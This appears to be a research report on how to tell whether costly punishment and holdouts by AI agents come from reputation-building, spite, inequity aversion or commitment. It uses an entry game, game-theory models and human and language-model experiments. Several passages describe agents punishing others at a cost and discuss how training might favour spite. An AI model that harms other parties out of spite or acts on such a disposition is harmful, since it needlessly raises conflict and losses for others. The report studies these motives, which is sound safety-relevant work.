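# Distinguishing reputation-building from spite, inequity aversion and commitment in AI agent behavior

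## One costly act, four possible motives

Costly punishment means accepting a loss to lower another party's payoff. A baker who sells bread below cost for a month when a rival opens across the street is punishing the rival in this sense, because both lose money. A holdout is the refusal of a deal that would leave the refuser better off than no deal. An example is a seller who values her old car at $700 and refuses $900 from her only buyer, knowing that the buyer could resell it for $2,000. Economists have studied both behaviors in people for decades, and researchers now run the same games with AI agents. In either case, it is hard to tell whether the agent is building a reputation, dislikes unequal outcomes, wants the other party to lose, or is carrying out a policy it fixed earlier.

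Holdouts are easy to produce in a laboratory. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the offer. If the second person rejects it, both get nothing. In their survey of such experiments, *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) put the chance of rejection at 40 to 60 percent for offers below a fifth of the sum.

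This work involves two kinds of AI agent: large language models and programs trained by reinforcement learning. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers usually train it further on human judgments. People compare its answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers use those predictions to train the first. The language model becomes an agent when other software gives it a description of a situation and carries out the action it writes. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward the actions that brought more of it. Language models already play punishment games. In *Outraged AI* (2025), the agent has 10 points, sees how someone else has divided 30 points with a third party, and can give up as many as 9 of its own to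 cut the divider's earnings to zero.

### The entry game

The running example is a small game in which a defender holds a market and an entrant decides whether to come in. If the entrant comes in, the defender either accommodates it or fights.

| What happens | Defender gets | Entrant gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 5 | 3 |
| Entrant enters, defender accommodates | 2 | 6 |
| Entrant enters, defender fights | 0 | 0 |

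Once the entrant is in, fighting lowers the defender's payoff by 2 compared with accommodating. Deterring an entry raises it by 3, from 2 to 5. The entrant gets 3 if it stays out, 6 if it enters and the defender accommodates, and 0 if the defender fights, so it gains by entering only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below one half. The defender faces one entrant after another, with the same payoffs each time.

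If there is only one encounter and both sides care only about their own payoffs, the defender accommodates because it gets 2 from accommodating and 0 from fighting. The entrant foresees this and enters. These assumptions therefore can't explain why a defender would fight.

The game is a rescaled version of one used in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) to study how a monopolist might scare off competitors. The rescaling changes nothing for players who care only about their own payoffs, but it matters for players who compare payoffs. In the original game, a fight lowers each side's payoff by one unit, so nobody could fight to narrow the gap between them. Here, a fight lowers the defender's payoff by 2 and the entrant's by 6, which reduces the gap from 4 to zero.

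### The four motives

Reputation-building is accepting a cost now so that others who learn of it will behave better toward the agent later. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, define a player's reputation as the beliefs others hold about its unknown characteristics, from which they predict what it will do. The defender who fights for this reason cares about nothing except its own total payoff. It gives up 2 today and hopes to collect 3 for every later entrant that stays away. With a single entrant still to come, the fight pays if it raises the chance of that entrant staying out by more than two thirds. (Why a sensible entrant should learn anything from past fights is a harder matter, which the theory of reputation has to answer.)

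Inequity aversion is a preference for smaller gaps between one's own payoff and another's. The standard formula comes from 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that a player with payoff x, facing another with payoff y, has the utility

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The α term is the penalty for being behind, and the β term is the penalty for being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is between 0 and 1 and no larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. At β = 1, a player would throw away a dollar to shrink its own lead, which they found implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A defender that accommodates ends up 4 behind, so its utility is 2 − 4α. Its utility after a fight is 0, so it fights when α is greater than one half.

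Spite is valuing another party's loss for its own sake, whatever the gap between payoffs:

U = x − σ · y, with σ greater than 0

Accommodation now gives the defender 2 − 6σ, so it fights once σ exceeds one third. Spite and inequity aversion differ when the defender is ahead. If the entrant stays out, the defender gets 5 and the entrant gets 3. A spiteful defender would still give up a little of its own payoff to reduce the entrant's, while an inequity-averse defender would not want the entrant's payoff to fall and, if anything, would like it to rise.

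The spite formula also covers the wish to be as far ahead as possible. If an agent values its own payoff plus k times its lead, x + k(x − y), it ranks every outcome exactly as the spite formula does with σ = k/(1 + k), so no choice between payoffs can distinguish the two motives. Raihani and Bshary (2019) argue in *Punishment* that much human punishment is competitive in this way and leaves the punisher level with the target or ahead of it, even if the target never changes its behavior.

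Commitment is carrying out a threat or policy fixed earlier, even when doing so is no longer in the agent's interest. A committed defender follows a rule, such as "fight every entrant", instead of weighing 2 against 0 at the moment of entry, so commitment has no utility formula. Adopting the rule may have been shrewd. If entrants know and believe the rule, they stay out, and the defender collects 5 every time without fighting. The rule hurts the defender only when somebody enters anyway. For a language-model agent, the rule might be in the operator's written instructions, or the agent might have announced it a few messages earlier.

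### Retaliation

Retaliation means harming a party because of what that party did, and it is easy to confuse with each of the four motives. In *Driving forces behind informal sanctions*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) describe it as the desire to harm those who committed unfair acts, and conclude that it was the most important fairness-driven motive for punishment in their cooperation games.

Retaliation responds to a past act, while reputation-building aims to influence future ones. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) makes the same distinction between retribution and deterrence. Retaliation doesn't require unequal payoffs, as inequity aversion does, but it does require a provocation, unlike spite. It is harder to distinguish from commitment, because an agent can commit to a rule about answering provocations. If a coin toss, rather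 than the entrant, decides that the entrant comes in, a retaliating agent has no provocation to answer, but the rule "fight every entrant" still applies.

There is good evidence that people respond to what someone chose to do as well as to the payoffs. In an experiment described in Fehr and Schmidt's survey, responders faced an offer of 2 out of 10. 45 percent rejected it when the proposer could have offered an even split instead, compared with 9 percent when the proposer's only alternative was to offer nothing. The payoffs from accepting or rejecting were the same in both cases, so someone motivated purely by inequity aversion would have responded the same way in each.

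The little evidence on language models points the other way. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) covers a repeated game in which agents contribute and can then punish one another. At every model size, the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12. This is evidence against tit-for-tat punishment, but it doesn't rule out retaliation for low contributions. The largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, aimed its punishment at low contributors, while several smaller models punished high contributors more.

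In the 2023 post *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton count vengefulness as a form of spite. This report treats the two separately because different experiments detect them.

### Why one fight settles nothing

Suppose an observer sees an entrant come in and the defender fight, leaving both with 0. Accommodation would have been worth 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 to either an inequity-averse defender with α = 0.6 or a spiteful one with σ = 0.4, so both would have fought. A selfish defender would also fight if it expected to deter the next entrant, as would a defender following a rule or one that reacts to being challenged with something like anger. Ten more fights under the same conditions would show that the behavior is stable but would rule out few, if any, of these explanations.

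Laboratory games also make these motives hard to separate. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) points out that in the usual designs, a person who meets a cheat both suffers a loss and ends up with less than the cheat. The usual price of punishment adds to the problem. One unit spent removes three from the target, so a single payment can avenge the loss, discourage the cheat and close the gap. (The entry game has the same ratio, 2 against 6.) The motive for holding out is no clearer. A responder who rejects a mean offer may dislike the inequality, or may be building a reputation. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes how responders who always reject unfair offers become known as tough bargainers and get better offers later.

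The same ambiguity arises with AI. *neuralFOMO* (2025) reports that the language model Qwen-3-30B gave up four points of its own to reduce an opponent's score, and calls this both spite-driven and a defining feature of envy. Under the definitions above, those are separate claims. If the opponent would otherwise have finished ahead, a large enough α explains the choice just as well as a positive σ.

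Reputation-building depends on whether later entrants will hear of the fight, inequity aversion on the size of the payoff gap, spite on how much the entrant stands to lose, and commitment on what the defender fixed beforehand. To tell these motives apart, an experimenter can vary one condition, hold the others constant and see whether the defender stops fighting. "Motive" here means only what the behavior depends on. To call a defender spiteful is to claim that it would keep fighting if nobody were watching and there were no payoff gap, but would stop if fighting no longer hurt the entrant. This does not imply that the defender feels malice, or feels anything.

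An agent's motive is defined by what its behavior depends on now, not by where that behavior came from. Macé and colleagues suggest that training could favor spite because a spiteful agent is frightening and others give way to it. Training could also favor spite more directly if only the highest scorer in a group survives selection, since harming the others then helps. An agent with either history is spiteful if its fights now depend on the other side's loss. So an experimenter who wrote an agent's reward function may still not know its motive.

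Motives can also combine. Suppose a defender with σ = 0.2 faces one more entrant, and a fight today would raise the chance of that entrant staying out by 40 percentage points. Spite alone would not make the defender fight, because accommodating is still worth 0.8 to it and fighting 0. Reputation alone would not either, because a selfish defender would give up 2 for an expected gain of 1.2. With both motives, the defender fights, because it gives up only 0.8 and values a deterred entry at 3.6 instead of 3, which raises the expected gain to 1.44. It would accommodate if the fight were hidden from the next entrant, but that would not show that spite played no part in the visible fight. People may well have mixed motives too. Claessens and colleagues had 2,010 people play six games designed to distinguish nine patterns of punishing or not punishing, and about two in five matched none of the nine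 exactly, though simple slips could account for some of that.

Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, propose inferring an AI system's preferences from its choices as the payoffs vary, and they estimate the weights for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They put its α at 0.18, close to the human 0.16, and its β at 0.67, against 0.24 for people. For both GPT-4o and people, β is larger than α, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. A defender with GPT-4o's weights would accommodate every entrant. But Chen and colleagues also found GPT-4o's choices strikingly insensitive to the payoffs, which is a reason to doubt that the two numbers describe any trade-off the model was making.

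### Why the motive matters

Suppose the operator of a marketplace where AI agents trade wants fewer fights and decides to hide each agent's past from its later opponents. This works against reputation-builders, because a selfish defender accommodates when fighting can't deter later entrants. Spiteful defenders still fight, and may do so more often because entrants can no longer see whom to avoid. If fewer than half of all defenders are spiteful, an entrant with no other information does best to enter every time, and every spiteful defender it meets will fight.

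Other remedies also work for some motives and not others. Compensating a defender for its shortfall would calm one that is averse to inequity but have no effect on one bound by a rule. Macé and colleagues add that people will want AI agents to punish sometimes, since an agent that never does is easy to exploit. A developer who trained away all costly punishment would remove useful deterrence along with the spite. They worry about spite because it reduces an agent's loss from starting a destructive conflict, as it did for the defender above, whose loss from fighting was 0.8 instead of 2.

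## Reputation-building and how much future remains

A reputation-builder fights to influence later entrants, so the number still to come should affect whether it fights. When none are left, fighting lowers the defender's payoff by 2 and brings no later benefit. A spiteful or inequity-averse defender has as much reason to fight the last entrant as the first, and a defender committed to the rule "fight every entrant" fights the last one too. The horizon is the number of encounters the agent knows are still to come. An experimenter can shorten it, lengthen it or announce that no encounters remain, and see whether the fighting changes.

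To interpret the results, we need to know what a selfish defender would do with a long horizon. Game theory's first answer was hard to believe.

### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten analyzed the entry game with a fixed number of entrants. A chain store operates in many markets, with one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide one after another whether to enter, and each knows what the store did to the earlier ones. Selten showed that a selfish store facing selfish competitors would never fight, however many markets there were. Most people would expect the store to fight the first few entrants to frighten off the rest, and Selten found that plausible too.

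The proof uses backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move. Whatever happened before, the defender faces the last entrant as it would in a single encounter, so it accommodates, and the entrant foresees this and enters. Fighting the second-last entrant would be worthwhile only if it kept the last one out, which it can't, so the defender accommodates again and the second-last entrant also enters. The same argument applies to each earlier entrant, back to the first.

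Milgrom and Roberts point out that, by this reasoning, the twentieth entrant should expect a peaceful welcome even if the defender has fought the previous 19, because no record of fights can make the entrant less certain about what the defender will do next. They trace that certainty to common knowledge, meaning that every player knows the payoffs, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. The result also depends on there being a last entrant. If entrants keep coming forever, a selfish defender can credibly threaten to fight each of them, although many other patterns of play are just as consistent with self-interest.

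### A small doubt about the defender

In 1982, Kreps and Wilson and, independently, Milgrom and Roberts resolved the paradox by making the entrants unsure what kind of defender they face. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the entrants suspect that the defender may be one that does better by fighting even in a single encounter. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, they suspect that it may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. In both models, a small share of defenders are "tough" and fight every entrant, while the rest are ordinary and have the payoffs of the entry game. An ordinary defender that fights may pass for tough, but one that accommodates once reveals that it is ordinary, and every later entrant comes in.

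A defender is tough in this sense if it is spiteful or inequity-averse enough to fight in a single encounter, or if a rule binds it to fight. On this theory, a reputation-builder imitates defenders with these three motives, and the imitation works only while entrants believe that some defenders really have them.

Reputation-building can work even when entrants have very little doubt that a defender is ordinary. Suppose there are 20 defenders, one tough and 19 ordinary, each facing its own series of entrants. An entrant sees its defender's record but not its type, and stays out if it thinks the chance of a fight is at least one half. The table shows the equilibrium, the pattern of play in which nobody gains by acting differently. It tracks the defenders that have never backed down, and assumes that every entrant comes in once four are left.

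| Entrants left | Defenders that have never backed down | How many of them would fight | What the entrant prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 20 | 20 | to stay out |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | to stay out |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | to enter |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | neither |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | neither |
| 1 | 2 | 1 (the tough one) | neither |

These numbers again come from working backward. Only a tough defender fights the last entrant, so the last entrant stays out only if at least half of the defenders with clean records are tough. One step earlier, four defenders have clean records and one of them is tough. If all three ordinary defenders fought, only one in four defenders with clean records would be tough, so the last entrant would come in and the ordinary defenders would have fought for nothing. If none of the three fought, the last entrant would assume that any defender that fought was tough, so an ordinary defender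 could give up 2 to gain 3. In equilibrium, one of the three fights, which leaves one tough and one ordinary defender with clean records and makes the last entrant indifferent between entering and staying out. If it stays out two times in three, the expected gain from fighting is two thirds of 3, which equals the 2 given up, so ordinary defenders are willing to fight some of the time.

So with two entrants left, the defenders that fight are twice as numerous as the tough ones. With three left they are four times as numerous, then eight times, until every defender fights. An entrant stays out when at least half of the defenders would fight, which means that with n entrants left, a share of tough defenders of at least

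0.5^n

is enough to deter. This is 6.25 percent with four entrants left and about 3.1 percent with five. A 5 percent share therefore deters while five or more entrants remain, and fails at four. With ten left, one tough defender in a thousand is enough. (The 0.5 is the chance of a fight at which this game's entrants break even, and other payoffs would change it.)

Nineteen ordinary defenders are willing to fight while six or more entrants remain. That number falls to 15 with five left, 7 with four, 3 with three, 1 with two and 0 with one. This decline is characteristic of reputation-building, and the clearest sign is that an ordinary defender never fights the last entrant. An experimenter who looks only at defenders that have never backed down shouldn't expect a steady decline. Among the ordinary defenders in that group, 37 percent fight with four entrants left, 43 percent with three and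 33 percent with two, because each fight weeds out some ordinary defenders and makes the remaining records more convincing.

A defender that fights an entrant it knows to be the last must have a reason other than building a reputation. Accommodating the last entrant is weaker evidence that a defender has no such reason. The mildly spiteful defender from the previous section (σ = 0.2) also accommodates the last entrant, even though its spite offset part of the loss from every earlier fight.

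Reputation-building is also hard to observe because an effective reputation leaves few fights to study. Milgrom and Roberts show that as entrants' doubt approaches zero, a fight would still deter further entry, but the chance that one ever happens also approaches zero. Experimenters often get around this by asking defenders in advance what they would do if somebody entered.

### When entrants can learn the type another way

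If a reputation works by keeping entrants unsure of the defender's type, information about that type should weaken it. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) extends the 1982 models by having everyone see a noisy signal of whether the defender is tough at the end of each period, whatever the defender has just done. An ordinary defender can still raise its reputation by fighting, but the signals tend to erode it.

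Deterrence can survive this. Dilmé and Kolb find a threshold for the cost of a fight, below which a long enough horizon still keeps every early entrant out, even when the defender starts with a poor reputation. Above the threshold, this no longer holds, however long the horizon or patient the defender. When the signals reveal almost everything, play approaches Selten's result, and when they reveal almost nothing, it approaches the 1982 result. Between these extremes, a signal that is more informative by the standard measures doesn't always reduce deterrence, so a test should compare full disclosure with none. For an AI agent, full disclosure might mean showing entrants its instructions and payoffs. A reputation-builder should then fight less, while a spiteful agent would still have its reason to fight.

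The closest experiment with people went against the theory. *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) used a ten-round game in which two players each chose to cooperate or defect, with one player moving first in each round. Both earned 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 12 and the other player earned nothing. In the theory, which is related to the chain-store model, the first mover suspects that the second may be a tit-for-tat player, who returns whatever the first mover has just done. A selfish second mover therefore imitates such a player until the end is near.

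At Ohio State University, 264 students played five of these games and then five more against new partners. In half of the sessions, first movers in the second set could read the second mover's whole record from the first. The students had not known that anyone would see these records, so they had no reason to make them look good, and a second mover who had turned on a partner late in a game was now revealed as selfish. Players known to be selfish can't pass as cooperative, so cooperation in these sessions should have collapsed.

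Cooperation did not collapse when the records were visible. First movers cooperated 60.9 percent of the time when they could see the records and 53.4 percent when they couldn't. Second movers were willing to return cooperation 73.1 percent of the time when the records were visible and 67.5 percent when they weren't. Both increases are statistically weak (the two-sided p-values are 0.126 and 0.141). Among second movers whose records marked them as selfish, only about a quarter went on to play mainly as defectors, and more than half cooperated.

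Cox and colleagues conclude that players were doing something simpler than reputation-building. In their model, players guess how many rounds the partner will go on cooperating and plan to stop in time, without asking what type the partner is. However, in 41.5 percent of the early games played by second movers whom they class as cooperators, the first mover defected first, so any plan the second mover had to defect late never came to light. The experiment also measured cooperation, and players had no option to pay to hurt anyone. Even so, the horizon test may not separate the two explanations, because players who simply plan to stop before the end will show the same late drop in cooperation as players who are managing what others believe about them. The drop shows that the future matters to players, but not that the 1982 mechanism is the reason.

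### Tests with people

Economists have also run the chain-store game with money at stake. In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994), one monopolist faced a different entrant in each of eight periods. Some monopolists were "weak" and earned more in any single period by giving way than by fighting. In some sessions the experimenters also added "strong" monopolists, who always earned more by fighting. Weak monopolists often fought all the early entrants, whether or not strong ones had been added.

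Fighting without planted types looks like a problem for the theory, since nobody in those sessions had a monetary reason to be tough. One explanation is that people arrive already suspecting that some players will act against their monetary incentives. Cox and colleagues recount an earlier lending game by Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt, whose results fitted the theory if lenders believed that 17 percent of borrowers with a selfish incentive would behave well anyway. When Camerer and Weigelt removed the planted types, play came close to what the theory predicts for lenders with that belief. This explanation doesn't reconcile the theory with the chain-store data, however. Jung and colleagues rejected several predictions of the Kreps–Wilson model and found departures from broader versions of it as well.

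Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, varied the horizon by having subjects at Princeton University face a known number of entrants, either four or eight. Entrants knew that one in three defenders had payoffs that committed them to fighting, and they could see what their defender had done before. An uncommitted defender earned 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 for giving way and 70 for fighting. Compared with giving way, fighting lost 90 points and deterring an entry gained 140, close to the ratio of 2 to 3 in the entry game. Each defender stated in advance what it would do if challenged, and everyone played the whole sequence four times.

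In equilibrium, uncommitted defenders facing eight entrants always fight the first three and fight less reliably after that, while those facing only four should sometimes give way from the start. In the experiment, defenders facing four entrants fought no less than those facing eight, and they fought the first entrant more often, by 24 percentage points. Most uncommitted defenders in both games gave way to the first entrant. Entrants also entered more often than predicted. In the four-entrant game, more than 80 percent entered in the first period, compared with about 36 percent in the model.

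Behavior at the end of the game fit the theory much better. Uncommitted defenders who had never backed down kept fighting up to the second-last entrant, longer than the model allows, and then mostly gave way to the last. Tingley and Walter report a milder excess in an earlier experiment by Jung and colleagues, where half of the inexperienced weak monopolists who had never backed down fought in the second-last period. In a separate version with a single entrant and no repetition, uncommitted defenders chose to fight only 8 percent of the time, so few subjects wanted to fight for its own sake. One subject explained the plan to fight three times and then stop: "At the fourth period no one's going to see the results of your action."

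The experimenters learned almost nothing from changing the total length of the game, but the last encounter and the one-shot version were informative. People seem to follow a rule like "look tough until the end" without working out how much they would gain from looking tough to the remaining entrants. Over the four repetitions, uncommitted defenders learned to fight early entrants more often, but they hardly changed how they treated late ones. Tingley and Walter suggest that early mistakes reduce a defender's payoff a lot and are easy to notice, while a wasted fight near the end reduces it only a little. The averages also hide how much subjects differed, since some gave way in every period and others fought in most of them.

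Tingley and Walter raise another possibility that the horizon test can't rule out. Some defenders may enjoy being known as strong, or hate being known as weak, and may stop fighting only when no later challenger will find out. They would stop at the last entrant, just as a profit-seeking reputation-builder does. To tell the two apart, an experiment would need onlookers who can never become opponents.

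A more direct method is to ask each person for two decisions at once, one for if this is the last round and one for if it is not. Cox and colleagues describe how Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens did this in a prisoner's dilemma with an uncertain end. Of the second movers who returned cooperation, between a third and two thirds did so only if the game would continue. This method compares each person with themselves and doesn't need a long series of games. The study again measured cooperation, but a defender could be asked for the same two decisions about fighting.

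### Tests with language models

Most horizon experiments on language models measure cooperation. The largest is by Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, and covers 25 models and 38 games. Most of the games last ten rounds, and the prompt includes that number along with the full history of play. In the cooperation games, which include several prisoner's dilemmas, the models of early 2026 ended in very different ways:

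| Model | Early cooperation | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 99 to 100 percent in round 1 | about 57 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 percent in round 1, above 54 percent through round 9 | 0 percent |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 2.7 percent in every round | under 2.7 percent |

People in comparable experiments usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round. Gemini's cooperation follows the pattern that indicates reputation-building, which shows that at least some models use the round number.

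The fall in Claude's cooperation from 100 percent to 57 percent may have little to do with the horizon. Affonso tested the frontier models against fixed programs, some of which defect often, with one trial for each combination of game and program. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and under 5 percent after its opponent defected. A model that responds this way would cooperate less as it met defectors, even if the end of the game had no effect on its choices.

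None of this shows how any of these models would treat a last entrant. A model could easily give something up to help the other side by cooperating in a final round, yet never give something up to hurt it by fighting in one.

Relatively small models can respond to whether a game has a fixed end without tracking how many rounds remain. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* tests the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in a game where four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pot. (A "level-k" player reasons a fixed number of steps, k, beyond a naive one.) Some agents read that the game would last ten rounds, and others that it had no fixed end and would continue after each round with a probability of 80 percent. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended version, while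 the smaller ones made no distinction. The open-ended game lasts only five rounds on average, but contributing more in it is sensible because backward induction requires a known last round. However, when the prompt announced that the current round was the final one, the same model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the settings tested.

This experiment also had a punishment stage, in which an agent could spend one token to remove three from another player. The results reveal little about reputation, because the agents knew that nobody would learn who had punished whom, so no punisher could build a reputation for toughness. At most, a punisher could hope to make the others contribute more, since the same four players stayed together throughout. But the chance to punish lowered the models' contributions in the last round by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on model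 size, whereas it raises people's by about 12. The punishment an agent received barely predicted the punishment it dealt, and several of the models that punished high contributors were already doing so in round 1, before they had anything to retaliate for. The horizon variations covered only contributions, so whether these models punish less as the end approaches remains unknown.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to a test of punishment. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro played a Cournot game, in which each firm picks a quantity and the price falls as the total rises. Each agent's profit was its quantity × (15 − total quantity). Both began at 5, the quantity at which neither gains by changing alone, and by round 5 both had come down to the more profitable 3.75. In round 6 the experimenters forced one agent up to 5.625, and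 the other raised its quantity to 5. When the experimenters then forced the first agent down to 2.5, the other returned at once to 3.75.

The agent's response of 5 barely counts as costly punishment. If the opponent had kept to 5.625, the most profitable reply would have been about 4.69. Producing 5 instead cost the agent about 0.1 in profit and its opponent about 1.8. But both had started at 5, so the agent may simply have gone back to it. The retaliation may also have been instructed. In the cooperative version of another game, about sharing network capacity, Yao and colleagues told the agents to punish anyone who exploited them. If the Cournot agents had a similar instruction, the retaliation was a policy the operator had fixed beforehand.

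As the game ended, cooperation faded. One agent rose to 4.5 in round 9, and the last round brought a quantity of 5.25, the exact best reply to 4.5. Yao and colleagues fitted a formula to the agents' behavior in which the term for punishment switches off in the final round, because the agents' written reasoning noted that punishing would no longer serve any purpose. The choices they report are a thinner basis for that claim. Their forced defection came with four rounds still to play. The missing test is the same defection in round 9, to see whether the agent gives up any profit in round 10 to answer it. These were also a few illustrative runs. (Agents with instructions to count only the current round played the ordinary selfish quantities.)

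The setting most like the entry game comes from a doctoral thesis, *The Role of Information and Algorithms in Digital Markets* (Parekh, 2025). In work with Arina Nikandrova, Parekh put OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in charge of an established firm that faced one potential rival after another, and told it to maximize the firm's long-run profit. The model chose the firm's output over 300 periods, in ten runs for each condition. An output of 50 was best for a monopolist, and about 75.5 was enough to drive a rival out. When a new rival appeared with a probability of one half in each period, GPT-4.1 produced 63 on average with no rival in the market and 66 with one. When a new rival was certain to appear, it averaged 70 with no rival in the market and 68 with one.

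This aggression was costly, since the firm gave up profit and its rivals also lost money, but it is unclear whether it was reputation-building. Parekh reads the high output in an empty market as an attempt to scare off entrants, who could see the quantity before deciding whether to enter. But GPT-4.1 also produced aggressively when the products differed enough that, in theory, only accommodation made sense. An agent that is aggressive whether or not aggression is profitable may simply be bad at finding the best quantity. The theory behind the experiment also differs from the chain-store model in two ways. First, driving out a rival is profitable because that rival leaves, whatever later entrants conclude from the record. Second, the series of entrants has no end, so there is no last entrant whose treatment could reveal the motive.

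### Looking ahead and failing to look ahead

The horizon test depends on the agent understanding what the end of the game means. An agent that doesn't understand this will keep fighting to the last entrant, so it will look the same as an agent with a fixed taste for fighting. Affonso admits that the Claude models may have cooperated in the last round because they value cooperation, or because they aren't inclined to apply backward induction to such choices. The same doubt applies to the Qwen models that kept contributing in an announced final round.

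A defender needs only one step of reasoning to accommodate the last entrant, which is to notice that nobody comes after it, so the test doesn't require full backward induction. An experimenter can check whether an agent can take that step by having it play against a single entrant. If it fights even then, with the payoffs in plain view, it has some reason to fight other than the effect on future play. If it accommodates a lone entrant but fights the last of eight, it is probably either not using the round number or following a habit from earlier rounds. The 8 percent figure from Tingley and Walter's one-shot version provides this check for their subjects. A positive control, meaning an agent whose motive is known in advance, can test the experiment itself. A simple program that maximizes its own total payoff and knows the number of entrants should stop fighting at the last one, and if it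 doesn't, the experiment is flawed.

Selten's defender reasons perfectly far ahead and never fights, so its record is identical to that of an agent that cares only about the current payoff. Either kind of agent could produce GPT-5 Nano's near-constant defection. A selfish agent has reason to build a reputation only if it believes that others are unsure what kind of agent it is. An experimenter who wants to see reputation-building therefore has to create that doubt, as Tingley and Walter did by announcing that a third of defenders were committed to fighting. The experimenter also has to make sure the agent knows that the entrants have heard the announcement.

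### A horizon the agent never learns

The other, more basic failure is to set a horizon the agent doesn't know about, since the horizon can influence an agent only through what the agent knows of it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, correct a mistake of this kind in their own earlier work. The first version of the paper compared seven language models' cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the backward-induction answer, which is to defect throughout. On checking the code, they found that every game had run for exactly 15 rounds, but the prompt had shown the current round number without saying when the game would end. Steady cooperation can be selfish when a player doesn't know when a game will stop, so Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the comparison.

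The same audit found that an apparent endgame decline in cooperation was largely a recording error. In the original records, cooperation fell to 76 percent late in the game, which looks like the start of the decline that the theory predicts. Most of that fall came from one model, Kimi K2, which often used up its 1,024-token limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. The software recorded these empty answers as defections, and they made up 1,498 of the model's 1,920 entries. Among real answers, cooperation was about 94 percent in the first two rounds and still about 90 percent in rounds 11 to 15.

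A similar fault could make an agent in a punishment game look as if it is building a reputation. In the Qwen experiment, the software counted any punishment decision it couldn't read as zero punishment. If answers become harder to read as the history in the prompt grows, punishment will seem to decline toward the last round, even if the agent never stopped punishing.

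## Varying whether future opponents see the act

Fighting an entrant brings no reputational benefit if future entrants never learn about it, just as it brings none when no entrants remain. Suppose a defender with ten entrants still to come learns that none of them will find out how it treats the current one. A reputation-builder will accommodate the current entrant, but would fight if the other ten were going to find out. An experimenter can therefore keep the offence, the payoffs and the horizon fixed and change only observability, meaning whether future opponents learn what the agent did.

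This comparison works at any point in a series of rounds, and the agent doesn't need to work out what a last round implies. But the agent must believe what it is told about who will see its choice. People mostly seem to believe it, but it is much less certain that recent language models do.

### What the difference measures

Suppose 60 percent of defenders fight when later entrants will see it and 40 percent fight when none will, so 20 percentage points of the fighting depend on being seen. Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999) call this kind of design subtractive in *The Covered Response Ultimatum Game*. Every motive can operate when others see the act. Hiding it removes the reputation motive, and the drop in fighting estimates how much that motive added. The remaining 40 percent must come from spite, inequity aversion, commitment or retaliation, but the comparison doesn't show which.

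The subtraction sorts acts by whether they depend on being seen, but one act can have two motives. The mildly spiteful defender from the first section (σ = 0.2) fought when the next entrant could see it and accommodated when the fight was hidden. It counts toward the 20 points, although a defender with the same prospects and no spite would not have fought at all. A very spiteful defender fights either way and counts toward the 40 percent, even if it also values its reputation. So the difference is a good estimate of how many fights would stop if nobody could see them, which a marketplace operator would want to know, but it can easily undercount the agents that care about reputation.

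The test can also miss an effect if the offence is so bad that every agent punishes it whether or not future opponents will see. Asking each agent for the worst offer it would accept makes a difference between the two conditions easier to detect.

### Experiments with people

*Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 2002) gives the fullest account of the authors' experiment with a simplified ultimatum game. The proposer could split 10 points evenly or keep 8 and offer 2. The responder could reject only the unequal offer. In Jerusalem and Bonn, 192 students played eight rounds each, never meeting the same partner twice. In the open sessions, proposers saw each response at once. In the covered sessions, they saw only a question mark and learned their total earnings after the last round.

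Responders rejected 22.5 percent of unequal offers in the covered sessions and 40.6 percent in the open ones. The first number is more reliable. Some responders clearly gave up money to punish a proposer who wouldn't know when they had been punished or by whom. The difference between the conditions is based on six sessions of each kind, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.090 (the 1999 version gives 0.051 for the same data). In one open session, responders rejected 12 of only 15 unequal offers. Without that session, the open average falls to 32.7 percent.

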